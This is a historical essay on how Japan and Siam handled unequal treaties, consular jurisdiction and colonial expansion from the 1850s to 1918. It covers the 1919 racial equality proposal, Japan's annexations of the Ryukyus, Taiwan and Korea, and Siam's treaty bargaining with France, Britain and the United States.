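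These honours alone are poor evidence of legal equality. Britain had long sent ambassadors to the sultan and gave him the Garter in 1856, but the consular courts in his empire stayed open. Japan had already got rid of its consular courts, and when it gained control of its tariff in 1911, it had the legal rights of a European state and more military power than most European states.

Japan's people did not receive the same welcome. In 1895 Kaiser Wilhelm II gave the tsar a picture that, according to a retired British diplomat, showed an Asian spectre menacing Europe and the United States. Pennanen quotes the diplomat recalling in 1899 that people had at first laughed at it. By then American newspapers were discussing the "yellow peril" seriously. Supporters of annexing Hawaii had claimed that Japan meant to seize the islands with the help of Japanese labourers there. The panic faded after the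 United States annexed the islands in 1898, but the idea of Japan as a threat remained. Japan's military victories had made it both respectable and frightening. In 1904 it sent Kaneko Kentaro to the United States to plead its cause, and *Sovereignty and the Laws of War* cites an article he published there that November, "The Yellow Peril is the Golden Opportunity for Japan".

Japan found it harder to answer the restrictions on its emigrants with articles. From 1901 Australia could turn away an immigrant who failed a dictation test in any European language the official chose. The Japanese consul in Sydney objected less to the principle of exclusion than to the law's classing his countrymen with Pacific islanders and Indians, since he thought the Japanese too civilized for that. In October 1906, a year after the Treaty of Portsmouth, the San Francisco school board ordered Japanese children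 into a separate school for Asians. Roosevelt got the order withdrawn. In return, under the "Gentlemen's Agreement" of 1907–08, Japan stopped giving passports to labourers bound for the American mainland. Japan thus avoided a law excluding the Japanese by name, but its labourers still could not go. In 1913 California barred foreigners who could not become citizens from buying farmland, and under American law that included the Japanese.

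At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, Japan sat as one of the five principal victors. In February its delegates, Makino Nobuaki and Chinda Sutemi, proposed that members of the new League of Nations should treat one another's nationals equally, without distinction of race or nationality. When that failed, they proposed a much weaker version on 11 April, which dropped the mention of race and asked only for a phrase in the preamble to the League's Covenant endorsing "the principle of the equality of Nations and the just treatment of their nationals".

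Eleven of the seventeen commission members present voted for the proposal, including the French, Italian and Chinese delegates. President Woodrow Wilson, in the chair, ruled that it had not passed because the vote was not unanimous. When the French delegate Ferdinand Larnaude pointed out that a majority had voted in favour, Wilson agreed but said the opposition was too strong. Most of the opposition came from the British Empire, above all from the Australian prime minister, William Hughes, who feared for his country's immigration law. Wilson also had difficulties with senators from the Pacific coast.

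Japan's racial equality proposal was less universal than its name suggests. The historian Naoko Shimazu has argued that Japan mainly wanted to secure its own position as a great power. The wording supports her view, since even the February version covered only nationals of League members and promised nothing to colonised peoples as such. Still, a vague phrase in the preamble to the League's Covenant would have committed the other powers to very little, and they gave Japan more substantial concessions at the Paris Peace Conference, including Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shandong and a permanent seat on the League's Council. In 1924 the United States Congress replaced the Gentlemen's Agreement with a law that excluded Japanese immigrants altogether.

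## Japan's rule over Taiwan and Korea as a claim to great-power rank

When Japan asked for equal treatment of League members' nationals in 1919, it was ruling Taiwan and Korea as colonies. The other four principal victors could hardly object to its colonial rule, since they all had colonies. In *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*, Suzuki (2005) argues that Japan had learned colonial rule from Europe along with treaties and law codes.

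Suzuki thinks newcomers to international society met two sets of rules, though many scholars of international relations describe entry as adopting only the cooperative ones, such as diplomacy and international law. European states treated one another as legal equals, but they claimed a right, even a duty, to force "civilization" on outsiders, and they could take over an outsider's sovereignty to do it. Japan's leaders met this coercive side first, when American warships arrived in 1853. They concluded that a civilized power had to treat the uncivilized this way, and that a colony would be evidence of rank.

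### The expedition to Taiwan

In 1871 a storm drove sailors from the Ryukyu Islands, a small kingdom between Japan and Taiwan, onto the Taiwanese coast, where aboriginal people killed fifty-four of the sixty-six. China claimed the whole of Taiwan but left much of the aboriginal territory alone. In October 1872 the American minister in Tokyo introduced the Japanese foreign minister, Soejima Taneomi, to Charles LeGendre, a former American consul in China who had pursued a similar case involving murdered Americans. Soejima hired LeGendre, who held that China could claim sovereignty over aboriginal land only if it civilized the people who lived there, and that otherwise a civilized state could take the land and civilize them itself.

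The argument required China to admit that it did not govern the area. In June 1873 Soejima's subordinate Yanagiwara Sakimitsu asked Chinese ministers what they meant to do about the killers. They told him that Taiwan had two kinds of savages, "ripe" ones under Chinese rule and others whom they could not control. Yanagiwara announced that Japan would send an expedition, then left. China had agreed to nothing, but Soejima reported to Tokyo that things had gone smoothly.

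Japanese troops landed in May 1874 and forced the tribe to surrender by July. In the talks that followed in Peking, Japan used arguments from Boissonade, its French legal adviser. It cited European jurists from Vattel to Bluntschli to argue that a state owned only the land it actually governed (Shahabuddin 2019, *The ‘Standard of Civilization’ in International Law*). The Chinese grand secretary Wenxiang wanted to leave international law out of the talks because he considered it a Western concept. In October China accepted that Japan had acted to protect its own subjects, and paid compensation. Japan withdrew without gaining a colony, but China had signed a text that described the Ryukyuans as Japanese.

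The expedition is Suzuki's main early example of conquest as a display of rank, but it only partly fits his argument. The office that ran it had the English title "Colonization Office", and Japanese prints showed soldiers in Western dress facing supposed cannibals. But LeGendre had advised Japan to present punishment as the "ostensible object" and keep quiet about annexation, which is hard to reconcile with taking a colony to impress others. The Western powers were not impressed. They worried about their trade and demanded that foreign ships and advisers leave the expedition. Sir Harry Parkes, the British minister in Tokyo, thought Japan was making "a false step" out of "national conceit".

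### The end of the Ryukyu kingdom

The Ryukyu kingdom had paid tribute to China for centuries, and the Japanese domain of Satsuma had controlled it since 1609. Japan had accepted this arrangement, but European law did not recognise a state with two overlords. Britain had also shown Japan that it could lose islands it held only loosely. In 1862 the British minister, Alcock, claimed the Bonin Islands, south of Tokyo, arguing that they had been uninhabited when Britain took possession and that Japan had forfeited any earlier rights. Parkes later added that nearness gave no title, since otherwise the Ryukyus might belong to China.

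Japan's first step still followed East Asian custom. In 1872 the emperor invested the Ryukyuan king, Shō Tai, as lord of a Japanese domain. The foreign ministry then took over the kingdom's treaties, including one signed with the United States in 1854. In 1875 Japan ordered the kingdom to stop sending tribute to China. The Ryukyuans replied that they regarded both countries as their parents. A Japanese official told them that the law of nations required them to end their subordination to two states. When China protested in 1878, Japan's foreign minister, Terashima Munenori, replied that China's investiture of Ryukyuan kings was a ceremony, like the pope's recognition of European kings, and did not amount to government.

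Ryukyuan officials in Tokyo then secretly asked the American, French and Dutch legations for help, since all three countries had treaties with the kingdom. The Japanese government found out and expelled the officials. In March 1879 it forced the king out of his palace by threatening to use force, and in April, despite the treaties, it made the islands Okinawa Prefecture.

### An unequal treaty for Korea

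Korea was China's most important tributary. In 1868 Japan sent a letter announcing its change of government, and the Koreans refused it because it gave the Japanese ruler a title they reserved for the emperor of China. Years of argument over protocol followed. In September 1875 the Japanese warship *Un'yō* went to survey the waters around Kanghwa Island, on the approach to Seoul, and Korean guns fired on it. Suzuki thinks Japan almost certainly meant to provoke the attack.

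The Japanese envoy Mori Arinori took the matter to Peking. Chinese officials cited their translation of Wheaton's textbook, which put waters within ten *li* (about three nautical miles) of the shore under the coastal state's control. Mori answered that Korea had signed no treaties, so it could not claim the protection of international law. European lawyers had made much the same argument about Asian states, including Japan.

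The Japanese envoys Kuroda Kiyotaka and Inoue Kaoru reached Korea with warships in January 1876. A Korean negotiator asked them what a treaty was. When Kuroda said it meant opening ports for trade, the Korean pointed out that the two countries had traded for 300 years without one. Kuroda replied that no country now traded without a treaty.

Article 1 of the Treaty of Kanghwa, signed that February, declared Korea an independent state with the same rights as Japan, in order to separate it from China. Article 10 gave Japan extraterritorial jurisdiction over its subjects in Korea. The Koreans saw little harm in this, because by custom the Japanese had always tried their own people there. Later that year Japan also obtained duty-free entry for its goods into Korea, while complaining that treaties limited its own tariffs to 5 per cent. The treaty supports Suzuki's argument better than the Taiwan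 expedition does, because it contains both codes of conduct, treating Korea as a sovereign equal in Article 1 and as an uncivilized country in Article 10.

### Taiwan as a colony

Japan acquired Taiwan in 1895 in the usual European way, by cession after a war. Under the Treaty of Shimonoseki, the inhabitants had two years to sell their property and leave, after which Japan could treat those who stayed as its subjects. Chinese officials and local leaders on the island proclaimed a republic in May and looked for foreign support, but no power recognised it. The Japanese army took about five months to occupy the main towns. Russia, Germany and France, which had made Japan return the Liaodong peninsula, let it keep Taiwan.

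Some Japanese writers presented the new colony abroad as Suzuki's theory would predict. In a 1907 English-language book on Taiwan, the politician Takekoshi Yosaburō wrote that Western nations had long believed that they alone were responsible for colonizing the rest of the globe, but that the Japanese had now come forward to share in "this great and glorious work".

### The protectorate over Korea

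After China's defeat, Korea's king, Kojong, took the title of emperor in 1897. His government had envoys abroad and treaties with the main Western powers, and it joined the Geneva Convention in 1903. Japanese troops entered neutral Korea at the start of the war with Russia, and on 23 February 1904 Korea signed a protocol that let Japan use its territory for the war in return for a guarantee of independence. According to *Sovereignty and the Laws of War*, Ariga, the Japanese army's former legal adviser, later claimed that Korea would have signed a month earlier if Russia had not protested. In August Korea agreed to take advisers on finance and foreign affairs whom Japan had chosen.

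Japan secured the consent of the other powers before it asked for Korea's. In July 1905 the American secretary of war, William Howard Taft, told the Japanese prime minister, Katsura Tarō, that Japanese control of Korea's foreign relations was a logical result of the war with Russia. Katsura assured him that Japan had no designs on the Philippines, which the United States had taken from Spain. In August Britain renewed its alliance with Japan and recognised Japan's right to take measures of "guidance, control and protection" in Korea. The new alliance also committed Japan to help defend British India. In September Russia accepted Japan's position in Korea in the Treaty of Portsmouth.

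Ito Hirobumi went to Seoul in November 1905 with a draft treaty. On 17 November, with Japanese troops around the palace, he questioned the Korean ministers one by one. The prime minister refused, but most of the others gave in, and the foreign minister signed. Kojong, the Korean emperor, never ratified the treaty, which handed Korea's foreign relations to the Japanese foreign ministry and put a Japanese resident-general in Seoul. It followed the European model of a protectorate, like the French one in Tunis, under which the local ruler kept his throne but could no longer deal with other states.

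European jurists held that threats against a state did not invalidate a treaty, because most peace treaties would then be void, but that threats against its negotiators did. In 1906 the French jurist Francis Rey argued that the Korean treaty was void because Japan had threatened Korea's negotiators, and because it had guaranteed Korea's independence the year before the treaty. His article appeared in Fauchille's journal, whose readers Japan had spent ten years trying to win over, but it did not change any government's policy.

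Kojong also had an 1882 treaty to rely on, in which the United States had promised to use its good offices if another power treated Korea unjustly. He sent Homer Hulbert, an American teacher, to Washington with a letter asking for help. Elihu Root, the secretary of state, put off seeing Hulbert until the United States had accepted the Japanese treaty. The United States then became the first power to close its legation in Seoul.

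### Korea's envoys at The Hague

In 1907 Kojong secretly sent three envoys, Yi Sang-sŏl, Yi Chun and Yi Wi-jong, to the second peace conference at The Hague to appeal to all the powers together. They arrived in late June, wanting seats as Korea's delegates and a chance to argue that the treaty of 1905 was invalid. The conference president, the Russian diplomat Aleksandr Nelidov, would not receive them without a request from the Dutch government, which had issued the invitations. The Dutch foreign minister refused to make one because the powers had accepted that Japan conducted Korea's foreign relations.

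The envoys gave the delegates a written protest, and Yi Wi-jong put their case to a meeting of journalists. Yi Chun died in The Hague on 14 July. Within days Japan forced Kojong to abdicate. A new agreement gave the resident-general control of Korean laws and senior appointments, and in August Japan disbanded the Korean army. Many of its soldiers joined a guerrilla war that had killed more than 17,000 Koreans by 1911, according to Japanese figures.

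Korea's legal argument was at least as good as the one Japan had used over the *Kowshing*, but Britain had wanted Japan's friendship, and no power needed anything from Korea that Japan could not provide. Russia might have had a motive to embarrass Japan at The Hague, but it had lost the war and was negotiating a settlement with Tokyo that summer.

On 22 August 1910 Japan and Korea signed a treaty in which the Korean emperor ceded all his sovereignty to the emperor of Japan. Korea ceased to be a state, and Japan declared an end to its treaties with other states and to the extraterritorial jurisdiction of foreign consular courts there. Japan kept the old Korean tariff for ten years, which made the change easier for foreign merchants to accept.

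### Other explanations of Japanese expansion

Japan sought security as well as rank through expansion. Its leaders had long feared that Russia would take Korea, which a German military adviser called a dagger pointed at Japan's heart. In 1890 the prime minister, Yamagata Aritomo, distinguished between Japan's territory and a "cordon of interest" around it, and warned that the Siberian railway would endanger Korea. Security explains the timing of Japan's moves in Korea better than Suzuki's theory does. Japan avoided a clash there after 1885, when Chinese forces looked strong, and took greater risks once it had a better army and the railway was under construction. Suzuki himself says that by the late 1880s China and Japan were in a "classic security dilemma", in which each side's defences alarmed the other. But security gave Japan little reason to colonize eastern Taiwan in 1874, when it could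 barely afford the expedition.

The historian Marlene Mayo attributes Japan's 1874 expedition to Taiwan to domestic politics. In 1873 the government had split over a proposal to send troops to Korea, and the opponents won. In January 1874 discontented samurai tried to kill Iwakura Tomomi, and in early February others rebelled at Saga. The cabinet approved the Taiwan expedition the same week. Mayo's account explains why ministers who had just rejected one expedition agreed to another, but not why the plans for a colony dated from 1872, before the crisis.

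According to Shahabuddin, Japanese rulers had copied the Chinese practice of ranking countries by their culture long before 1853, and had put Korea below Japan. In the eighteenth century the scholar Motoori Norinaga wrote that all other countries should honour Japan and submit to it. These ideas help to explain why Korea's refusal of the letter of 1868 caused such anger in Japan, at a time when few Japanese were thinking about their rank in Europe. But they did not require Japan to install a governor-general or create a prefecture, and for more than 250 years they had allowed the Ryukyu kings to keep their throne and also pay tribute to China. Shahabuddin does not claim that the older ideas led directly to the later empire. He thinks that by the 1880s Japanese writers were expressing the old claim to superiority in European terms, as when Fukuzawa urged Japan to treat China and Korea exactly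 as Westerners did.

Suzuki is most convincing on the legal form of Japanese expansion and the contrast with China. Both countries faced Western warships and had ranked their neighbours as inferiors. China bought Western arms and sent out diplomats, but it kept its tributaries and did not try to become a civilized power in European eyes. Japan used European law to break up the tributary system, even where an ambiguous arrangement had done Japan little harm. Still, Japan's use of legal language does not prove that it wanted great-power rank, because it also needed good legal arguments to keep the Western powers from intervening.

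Britain signed a revised treaty before Japan took Taiwan, so colonies did not win Japan legal equality. Shahabuddin and Ono both date treaty revision later, to after the victory over China. Colonies may have helped Japan to count as a great power, but it gained them by winning wars, and the wars impressed foreigners more. The art critic Okakura Kakuzō, writing in English in 1906 and without mentioning Taiwan, said that Westerners had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and called it civilized once it began killing on a large scale in Manchuria.

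## Foreign legal advisers and Siam's treaties before 1917

Japan defeated a European power in 1905, but Siam had little chance of doing the same. When France blockaded its coast in 1893, Siam gave way within weeks. Its government instead negotiated to regain jurisdiction over foreigners, and hired foreign lawyers to draft its laws and argue its case.

Japan had also employed foreign legal advisers, since at first few people in Japan or Siam knew enough European law to write the codes the powers wanted. Besides Boissonade, it employed Henry Denison, an American lawyer who advised the foreign ministry from 1880 until his death in 1914. Numnonda's *The First American Advisers in Thai History* quotes King Chulalongkorn, who ruled Siam from 1868 to 1910, as saying that employing foreigners was like having "ready-made textbooks".

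A foreign adviser might put his own country or career first. In Japan, Boissonade had opposed a plan for foreign judges in 1887 even though it would have created posts for European jurists like himself. Siam could not count on its own advisers to be as selfless, so it took precautions.

### Choosing an adviser

Chulalongkorn reasoned that a British adviser would alarm France and a French one would alarm Britain, so in 1892 he appointed a Belgian, Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, who had helped found the Institut de Droit International. As General Adviser, Rolin-Jaequemyns could give his opinion on any government business without waiting for a minister to ask. But he had no executive power, and he described his functions as "merely consultative".

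Siam could safely employ a Belgian adviser because Belgium was weak, but that weakness also meant Belgium could do nothing for Siam. When Rolin-Jaequemyns left in 1902, Phraya Suriya, the Siamese minister in Paris, looked for a successor. Oblas's *Treaty Revision and the Role of the American Foreign Affairs Adviser 1909-1925* describes how Phraya Suriya considered a Dutchman but suspected he would conspire with the French. He settled on an American. The United States had opposed the break-up of China and had no territory bordering Siam. It had recently taken the Philippines, but Phraya Suriya saw its growing influence in Asia as an advantage.

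The Siamese interviewed Edward Strobel, a Harvard professor of international law and former diplomat, in Paris. The Siamese government gave him a two-year renewable contract at £3,000 a year, with a house in Bangkok, so he did not depend on Washington for his salary. Jens Westengard, who had taught at Harvard Law School, came as his assistant in 1903 and succeeded him in 1908. Two later advisers, Eldon James and Francis Sayre, also came from Harvard.

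The best evidence that Westengard, an American, was loyal to Siam is a 1916 complaint from William Hornibrook, the American minister in Bangkok. Hornibrook reported that Siam had appointed 177 British subjects in Westengard's time while cutting the number of Americans, and that Westengard had given the legation neither information nor support. Westengard had also recommended abolishing the title of General Adviser, which Hornibrook thought would damage American prestige. King Vajiravudh, Chulalongkorn's son, dropped the title when the young American lawyer Wolcott Pitkin took over, and ignored protests from Washington.

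### The crisis of 1893 and the protégés

France claimed the land east of the Mekong, citing old Cambodian and Vietnamese rights. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the Chao Phraya river to Bangkok, and the blockade followed. Siam accepted a French ultimatum, gave up the east bank of the Mekong and paid an indemnity. French troops occupied the Siamese port of Chantaboon (now Chanthaburi) as security and were still there ten years later. Siam also had to keep its forces out of a zone 25 kilometres wide on its own side of the Mekong.

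The treaty of 1893 led to a further dispute, over which residents of Siam came under French jurisdiction. It let former inhabitants of the east bank who lived in Siam go home. French consuls read this as giving them jurisdiction over those who stayed, and over their children and grandchildren. Numnonda, in *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909*, reports that anyone who paid a small fee and declared that his ancestors came from the east bank could get a French certificate. Many Chinese residents also registered as French. Britain also had Asian subjects in Siam, mostly Shans, Burmese, Indians, Chinese and Malays. By the mid-1890s they numbered about 11,800, compared with perhaps 6,000 French subjects.

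A man with a foreign certificate could pass as Siamese when he sued a neighbour, then show the certificate and claim his consul's protection when the neighbour sued him. In 1904 the Siamese police arrested a man named Ploy for wounding someone. He first said he was in the Siamese navy, then showed a French certificate identifying him as Cambodian. Investigators found that he and his father were Siamese and had served in the navy for more than ten years, and he had a sailor's tattoo on his wrist. Siam still handed him over at the French consul's insistence.

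Siam therefore cared more about Asian protégés than about the few Europeans in Bangkok. It already had a partial remedy in the north. Under an 1883 treaty with Britain, a Siamese "international court" at Chiengmai (now Chiang Mai) tried cases involving British subjects. The consul could attend and, if dissatisfied, transfer a case to his own court. France accepted a similar arrangement for the north in 1904, as did Denmark and Italy in 1905.

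### The penal code of 1908

To go further, Siam needed modern legal codes. The first was the penal code of 1908, drafted by a committee that included a Japanese jurist, Tokichi Masao. In *The New Penal Code of Siam*, a paper he read to the Siam Society in Bangkok that July, Masao said the drafters had planned for the end of consular jurisdiction. The code covered foreigners as well as Siamese, including foreigners abroad who forged Siamese money or committed offences against the king. Boissonade had left such a provision out of Japan's code because the end of the consular courts seemed so far off, and according to Masao, the omission was one of the main reasons Japan later had to write a new code.

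The committee drew on French, Italian, Indian and Japanese law. It gave each offence a minimum and a maximum sentence, with a wider range than French law allowed. English judges had more freedom, but Masao thought the English system needed "almost superhuman" judges, while judges with fair training could apply the French one. The code had one kind of imprisonment, while Boissonade's had eleven. A court could suspend a first offender's sentence of up to a year, and the sentence lapsed if he did not reoffend for five years.

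In the discussion that followed, J. Stewart Black, a British adviser to the justice ministry, said that the French legislative adviser, Georges Padoux, was chiefly responsible for the code's final shape. C. Naylor, who had long experience of Siamese criminal law, thought the code too ambitious and would have preferred one like the Indian penal code. A Siamese judge who had qualified as an English barrister had begun a draft on that model about fifteen years earlier, but the government had not wanted it. Naylor also regretted that the new code did not include whipping as a punishment.

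### Cambodian provinces for French jurisdiction

Strobel stopped in Paris in November 1903, on his way to Bangkok, and helped revive talks with France that were close to collapse. Once in Siam, he persuaded the king that refusing the French terms would only bring harsher ones. Under a treaty of February 1904, France agreed to leave Chantaboon, and Siam gave France Krat (now Trat), further down the same coast.

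In early 1907 France asked for Battambang, Siemreap and Sisophon, Cambodian provinces under Siamese rule. Siemreap contained the ruins of Angkor. Siam had refused a similar demand in 1897. This time France offered to return Krat and give up a wedge of land in the north-east. Strobel thought the exchange too favourable to France and asked France to also give up jurisdiction over its Asian subjects. The two governments signed on 23 March 1907, after barely a month of talks.

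The treaty divided French Asian subjects by the date they had registered. Those already on the French lists came under international courts, which Siam would now set up throughout the country. The consul could still remove their cases, but only in matters that no Siamese code yet covered. Those who registered later came under the ordinary Siamese courts. French citizens were not affected. French Asian subjects also gained the right to own land and live anywhere in Siam, and had to pay the same taxes as the Siamese.

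Strobel improved the bargain, which Numnonda calls a master stroke on his part, but France had wanted the provinces for years and, as Numnonda also suggests, may have been tired of defending people who differed little from the Siamese. Strobel got something in return for land that France might eventually have taken anyway.

### Malay states for British jurisdiction

Britain was harder to satisfy because it would not treat its Asian and European subjects differently. In talks that broke down in 1905, Strobel asked for jurisdiction over Britain's Asian subjects alone, but a Foreign Office official objected to "fresh artificial discriminations based on race or colour". Any British concession would therefore have to cover Europeans too, and Britain would want more in return.

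In 1907 Strobel suggested to Ralph Paget, the British minister, that Siam could give up Kedah, Kelantan and Trengganu, Malay sultanates that sent the Siamese king ornamental trees of gold and silver as tribute. Siam had little control over them. A secret convention of 1897 also required Siam to get British consent before granting land or mining concessions to foreigners in much of the peninsula. Strobel expected Britain to take the states sooner or later and give nothing in return, and he told the king that a surgeon sometimes had to amputate a diseased limb to save the body.

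Strobel had made this offer while King Chulalongkorn was in Europe and did not put it to him until November. The king said of Kelantan and Trengganu, "I feel no interest in those States", but he hesitated over Kedah. When Britain asked for more, Siam added Perlis, the Langkawi islands and part of Rahman, but refused to give up Pattani or Setul (now Satun).

After Strobel died in January 1908, King Chulalongkorn became harder to persuade. Strobel had been willing to put all British subjects under international courts. The king objected that France had already agreed to ordinary Siamese courts for new registrants, and would demand the same terms if Britain got better ones. Paget gave way. Many princes at court opposed the whole treaty, arguing that foreign jurisdiction was disappearing anyway and that Siam would have to concede less to end it each year it waited. Paget then announced that he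 would leave Bangkok on 10 March 1909, with or without a treaty. Westengard obtained the king's consent the night before Paget was due to leave.

Siam transferred its rights over Kelantan, Trengganu, Kedah and Perlis to Britain that July. Britain cancelled the secret convention, and the Federated Malay States, a group of sultanates under British protection, lent Siam up to £4 million at 4 per cent to build a railway down the peninsula. The two treaties left French and British subjects in the following position:

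| People | Court | Transfer to ordinary Siamese courts |
|---|---|---|
| French Asian subjects registered before 23 March 1907 | International courts | When all the Siamese codes were in force |
| French Asian subjects registered later | Ordinary Siamese courts | Immediate |
| French citizens | French consular court, or the international court in the north | None agreed |
| British subjects, Asian or European, registered before 10 March 1909 | International courts | When all the Siamese codes were in force |
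| British subjects, Asian or European, registered later | Ordinary Siamese courts | Immediate |

A British consul also lost the power to remove a case once Siam had promulgated a code on the subject and sent the text to the legation. The penal code was already complete, so he could lose this power in most criminal cases almost at once.

Britain still insisted on safeguards that distinguished by race. Whenever a British subject was the defendant, a European legal adviser had to sit in the trial court. If the defendant was "not of Asiatic descent", the adviser sat as a judge and his opinion prevailed. Two European judges had to sign every judgment on appeal. Numnonda writes that the Siamese proudly claimed to be equal to Japan in legal matters. That was an exaggeration, because by 1909 a Japanese court could convict an Englishman without consulting any European.

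Similar terms had forced out Japanese foreign ministers in 1887 and 1889. But Siam chose and paid its European judges, and Westengard refused to promise in writing that they would be British. Prince Devawongse, the foreign minister since 1885, also got Paget to agree that once Siam no longer needed the advisers, Britain would consider dropping the requirement without asking for anything in return. This was a sensible precaution, since Siam had already ceded territory twice.

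Strobel had argued that Siam was ceding the Malay states in return for cancelling the secret convention, and that jurisdiction was a separate matter. The king could not use this argument in public because he refused to publish the convention for fear of angering France and Germany. The convention became public in 1910, when the government of India printed it by mistake.

Nobody had consulted the sultans. The Sultan of Kedah said, "My country and my people have been sold as one sells a bullock". The Sultan of Kelantan had begged to stay with Siam, and the Sultan of Trengganu called the Siamese thieves for giving away what was not theirs. His complaint had some basis, since even the British Colonial Office thought Siam had ceded something less than sovereignty. Siam used European law to exchange tributary states for jurisdiction over foreigners, whereas Japan had used it to turn a tributary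 kingdom into a prefecture.

### The American offer

Paget reported in 1907 that Strobel now conducted Siam's foreign affairs. Strobel started the negotiations with Britain, and without him Siam might not have offered the Malay states. But the king changed the terms on jurisdiction. The talks with the United States show more clearly who decided, because the adviser and the foreign minister openly disagreed.

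In August 1909 Westengard asked the Americans to give up their consular courts. Most Americans in Siam were missionaries, and their board in New York agreed to put them under Siamese courts, partly because they would gain secure title to their land. But the State Department wanted a general rule that it could also apply to China. It pointed to its 1894 treaty with Japan, under which American jurisdiction ended only after Japan had completed its codes. It offered to give up jurisdiction in Siam on the same condition and to grant Siam tariff autonomy, provided that Siam gave American goods most-favoured-nation treatment.

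Westengard was disappointed by the condition on the codes but delighted with the tariff clause, and he wanted to accept the terms. He argued in April 1912 that Siam could not pay for modern government with import duties of 3 per cent, and that bargaining for small increases meant "heavy prices for slight advantage".

Prince Devawongse refused the American offer for reasons that Oblas sets out in *A Very Small Part of World Affairs*. Britain had already put new registrants under Siamese courts without waiting for all the legal codes to be completed. Devawongse thought that if Siam now accepted less from the United States, Britain and France would conclude that it had changed its policy and would make no more concessions until the codes were complete. He wanted an American treaty that confirmed the British terms of 1909. King Vajiravudh agreed with him in October 1912, and Siam turned the offer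 down.

Devawongse seems to have had the better argument on jurisdiction. The tariff clause was also worth less than Westengard thought, at least in the short term, because American goods would still pay only 3 per cent until the other powers gave up that limit too. Japan's American tariff agreement of 1878 had faced the same problem. Westengard answered that Siam would at least not have to negotiate later for the Americans to give up separate rights.

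Although his advice had been rejected, Westengard went back to Washington in 1913 and 1914 to seek the terms that Devawongse wanted. In the autumn of 1914, after the Ottoman government had cancelled the capitulations, an American official told him that Siam would have to wait for a settlement with Turkey. Westengard asked whether a law-abiding country should suffer because another had broken the law. In 1915 Hornibrook wanted an American legal adviser in every case involving an American, which Westengard also resisted. He continued these efforts after leaving Siamese service that year.

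By the spring of 1916 the State Department had a draft that gave Siam both jurisdiction and tariff autonomy, subject to most-favoured-nation treatment. Washington then asked for an article on religious toleration. Siam was willing to agree, but the United States entered the First World War in April 1917 and the talks stopped. Holding out had brought Siam better terms than those Devawongse had refused, but after eight years it still had no American treaty.

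### Siam between Britain and France

A common explanation for Siam's survival is that Britain and France wanted a buffer between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. In January 1896 the two powers promised each other not to send troops into the valley of the Menam, the river on which Bangkok stands, or to seek special privileges there. Siam was not a party to the agreement and had no way to enforce it.

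The promise by Britain and France covered only the valley at the centre of the kingdom, and the land that Siam gave up in 1904, 1907 and 1909 lay outside it. The view that Siam survived as a buffer between the two powers therefore also fits where it lost land. Numnonda doubts that Anglo-French rivalry could have saved Siam without Chulalongkorn's skill. Chulalongkorn did know when to yield, but Siam's location gave him two powers to negotiate with, an advantage that the rulers of Korea had lost by 1905.

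Being a buffer between Britain and France did not give Siam jurisdiction over foreigners. The two powers could have kept the country independent while keeping their consular courts, as they did in the Ottoman Empire after 1856. Their rivalry helped Siam to bargain, because Britain did not want to lag behind once France had made a concession in 1907. But it also increased what Siam had to give in return. Paget argued that since France had received territory for giving up part of its jurisdiction, Britain could expect the same.

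Siam also made some use of Germany, whose engineers ran its railway department. Britain did not want Germans building a line towards Malaya, and one of its diplomats complained that the Siamese were bringing in Germany as a counterweight. Siam agreed to have a British chief engineer and to keep the new line separate from the German-run railways until it was finished. But it would not let the lender supervise construction, and it paid a slightly higher interest rate to keep control of the work.

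## Siam's entry into the First World War and the treaties that followed

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its treaty talks with Siam stopped, but its example gave King Vajiravudh a reason to join the war. Siam had been neutral since August 1914. Germany had no colonies on Siam's borders and had taken none of its land. German ships carried so much of Siam's trade that it collapsed for several weeks when they stopped sailing in 1914. A British government report filed as *CO129-445* (1917) ranked prewar German influence in Siam second only to Britain's.

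The royal family disagreed about the war. According to the historian Stefan Hell's article *Siam* (2015) in 1914-1918-online, the king and his foreign minister, Prince Devawongse, sympathised with Britain but preferred to stay out. Prince Chakrabongse, the country's most senior officer, and Prince Charoon, the Siamese minister in Paris, wanted to join the Allies. Princes Paribatra, Mahidol and Rangsit had studied in Germany and were strongly pro-German.

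Before April 1917, joining the Allies meant fighting beside Britain and France, the two powers that had taken Siamese territory. American entry made the choice easier to defend, and President Wilson appealed to neutral countries to follow him. *The Chargé in Siam (Arnold) to the Secretary of State* relays a note that the Russian minister in Bangkok circulated in late April. The minister argued that the situation had "radically changed" because the war was no longer one coalition against another but a struggle for the rights of humanity. After three years of fighting, a German victory also looked less likely. The king sided with those he called the "young Siamese" against the old guard and chose war.

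Hell thinks the king took Siam into the war partly to get rid of the unequal treaties. Oblas doubts it. At the end of 1918 Devawongse was still working on a modest treaty with France, modelled on the British one of 1909, and the Siamese minister in London had done nothing to win support for a new British treaty. Prince Wan, who had worked for the Siamese delegation in Paris, wrote in a 1971 note to Oblas's article that the king alone made the decision, and that he was thinking of Siam's international position rather than an advantage in negotiations. This is good evidence that Siam had no plan to overturn the treaties in 1917, although a king who wanted higher standing for Siam must have hoped that the treaties would eventually change too.

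### Ships, prisoners and lorry drivers

Siam declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary on 22 July 1917. At daybreak it put guards on all German and Austro-Hungarian nationals in the country. It interned 193 men at a military hospital in Bangkok and 124 women and children, including the Thai wives of Germans, at the German Club. Conditions were good, but Britain did not trust Siam to hold the prisoners securely and pressed for their removal. In February 1918 Siam sent them to camps in British India, where they stayed until 1920.

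Nine German merchant ships had sheltered in Siamese waters since 1914, and the Siamese seized them before the crews could seriously damage them. After months of thought, the government let the Allies have the seven largest and kept two. It also closed the German firms, which delighted their British competitors. When the communications minister worried about running the railways without German experts, the king replaced him, according to a book extract on the blog Far Outliers (2021).

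Nine Siamese students were still in Germany, and the Germans locked them up in Celle Castle with captured officers. The students rented a piano and paid a French officer to cook for them. One of them died there in October 1918. The others later volunteered as interpreters for the Siamese troops in France.

France first suggested that Siam send troops, proposing an ambulance unit of Siamese students in Europe, then drivers and airmen. The Siamese army had little modern equipment, but it had a flying squadron. Siam raised 1,284 volunteers, 414 for an aviation corps and 870 for a motor transport corps. Some Buddhists objected to taking part in any war.

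Siam sent troops to France mainly to show Europeans that it was a modern, sovereign state. When they landed at Marseille on 30 July 1918, French officials briefly mistook them for colonial troops from Indochina, which horrified the Siamese diplomats waiting to meet them.

The aviation corps went to French flying schools and never reached the front. In October the motor corps began driving supplies behind the lines in Champagne. Its French liaison officers were supposed to advise the Siamese commanders but started giving orders directly to the men. 1914-1918-online attributes this largely to racism. The quarrel grew so serious that the king and his advisers considered calling the whole force home.

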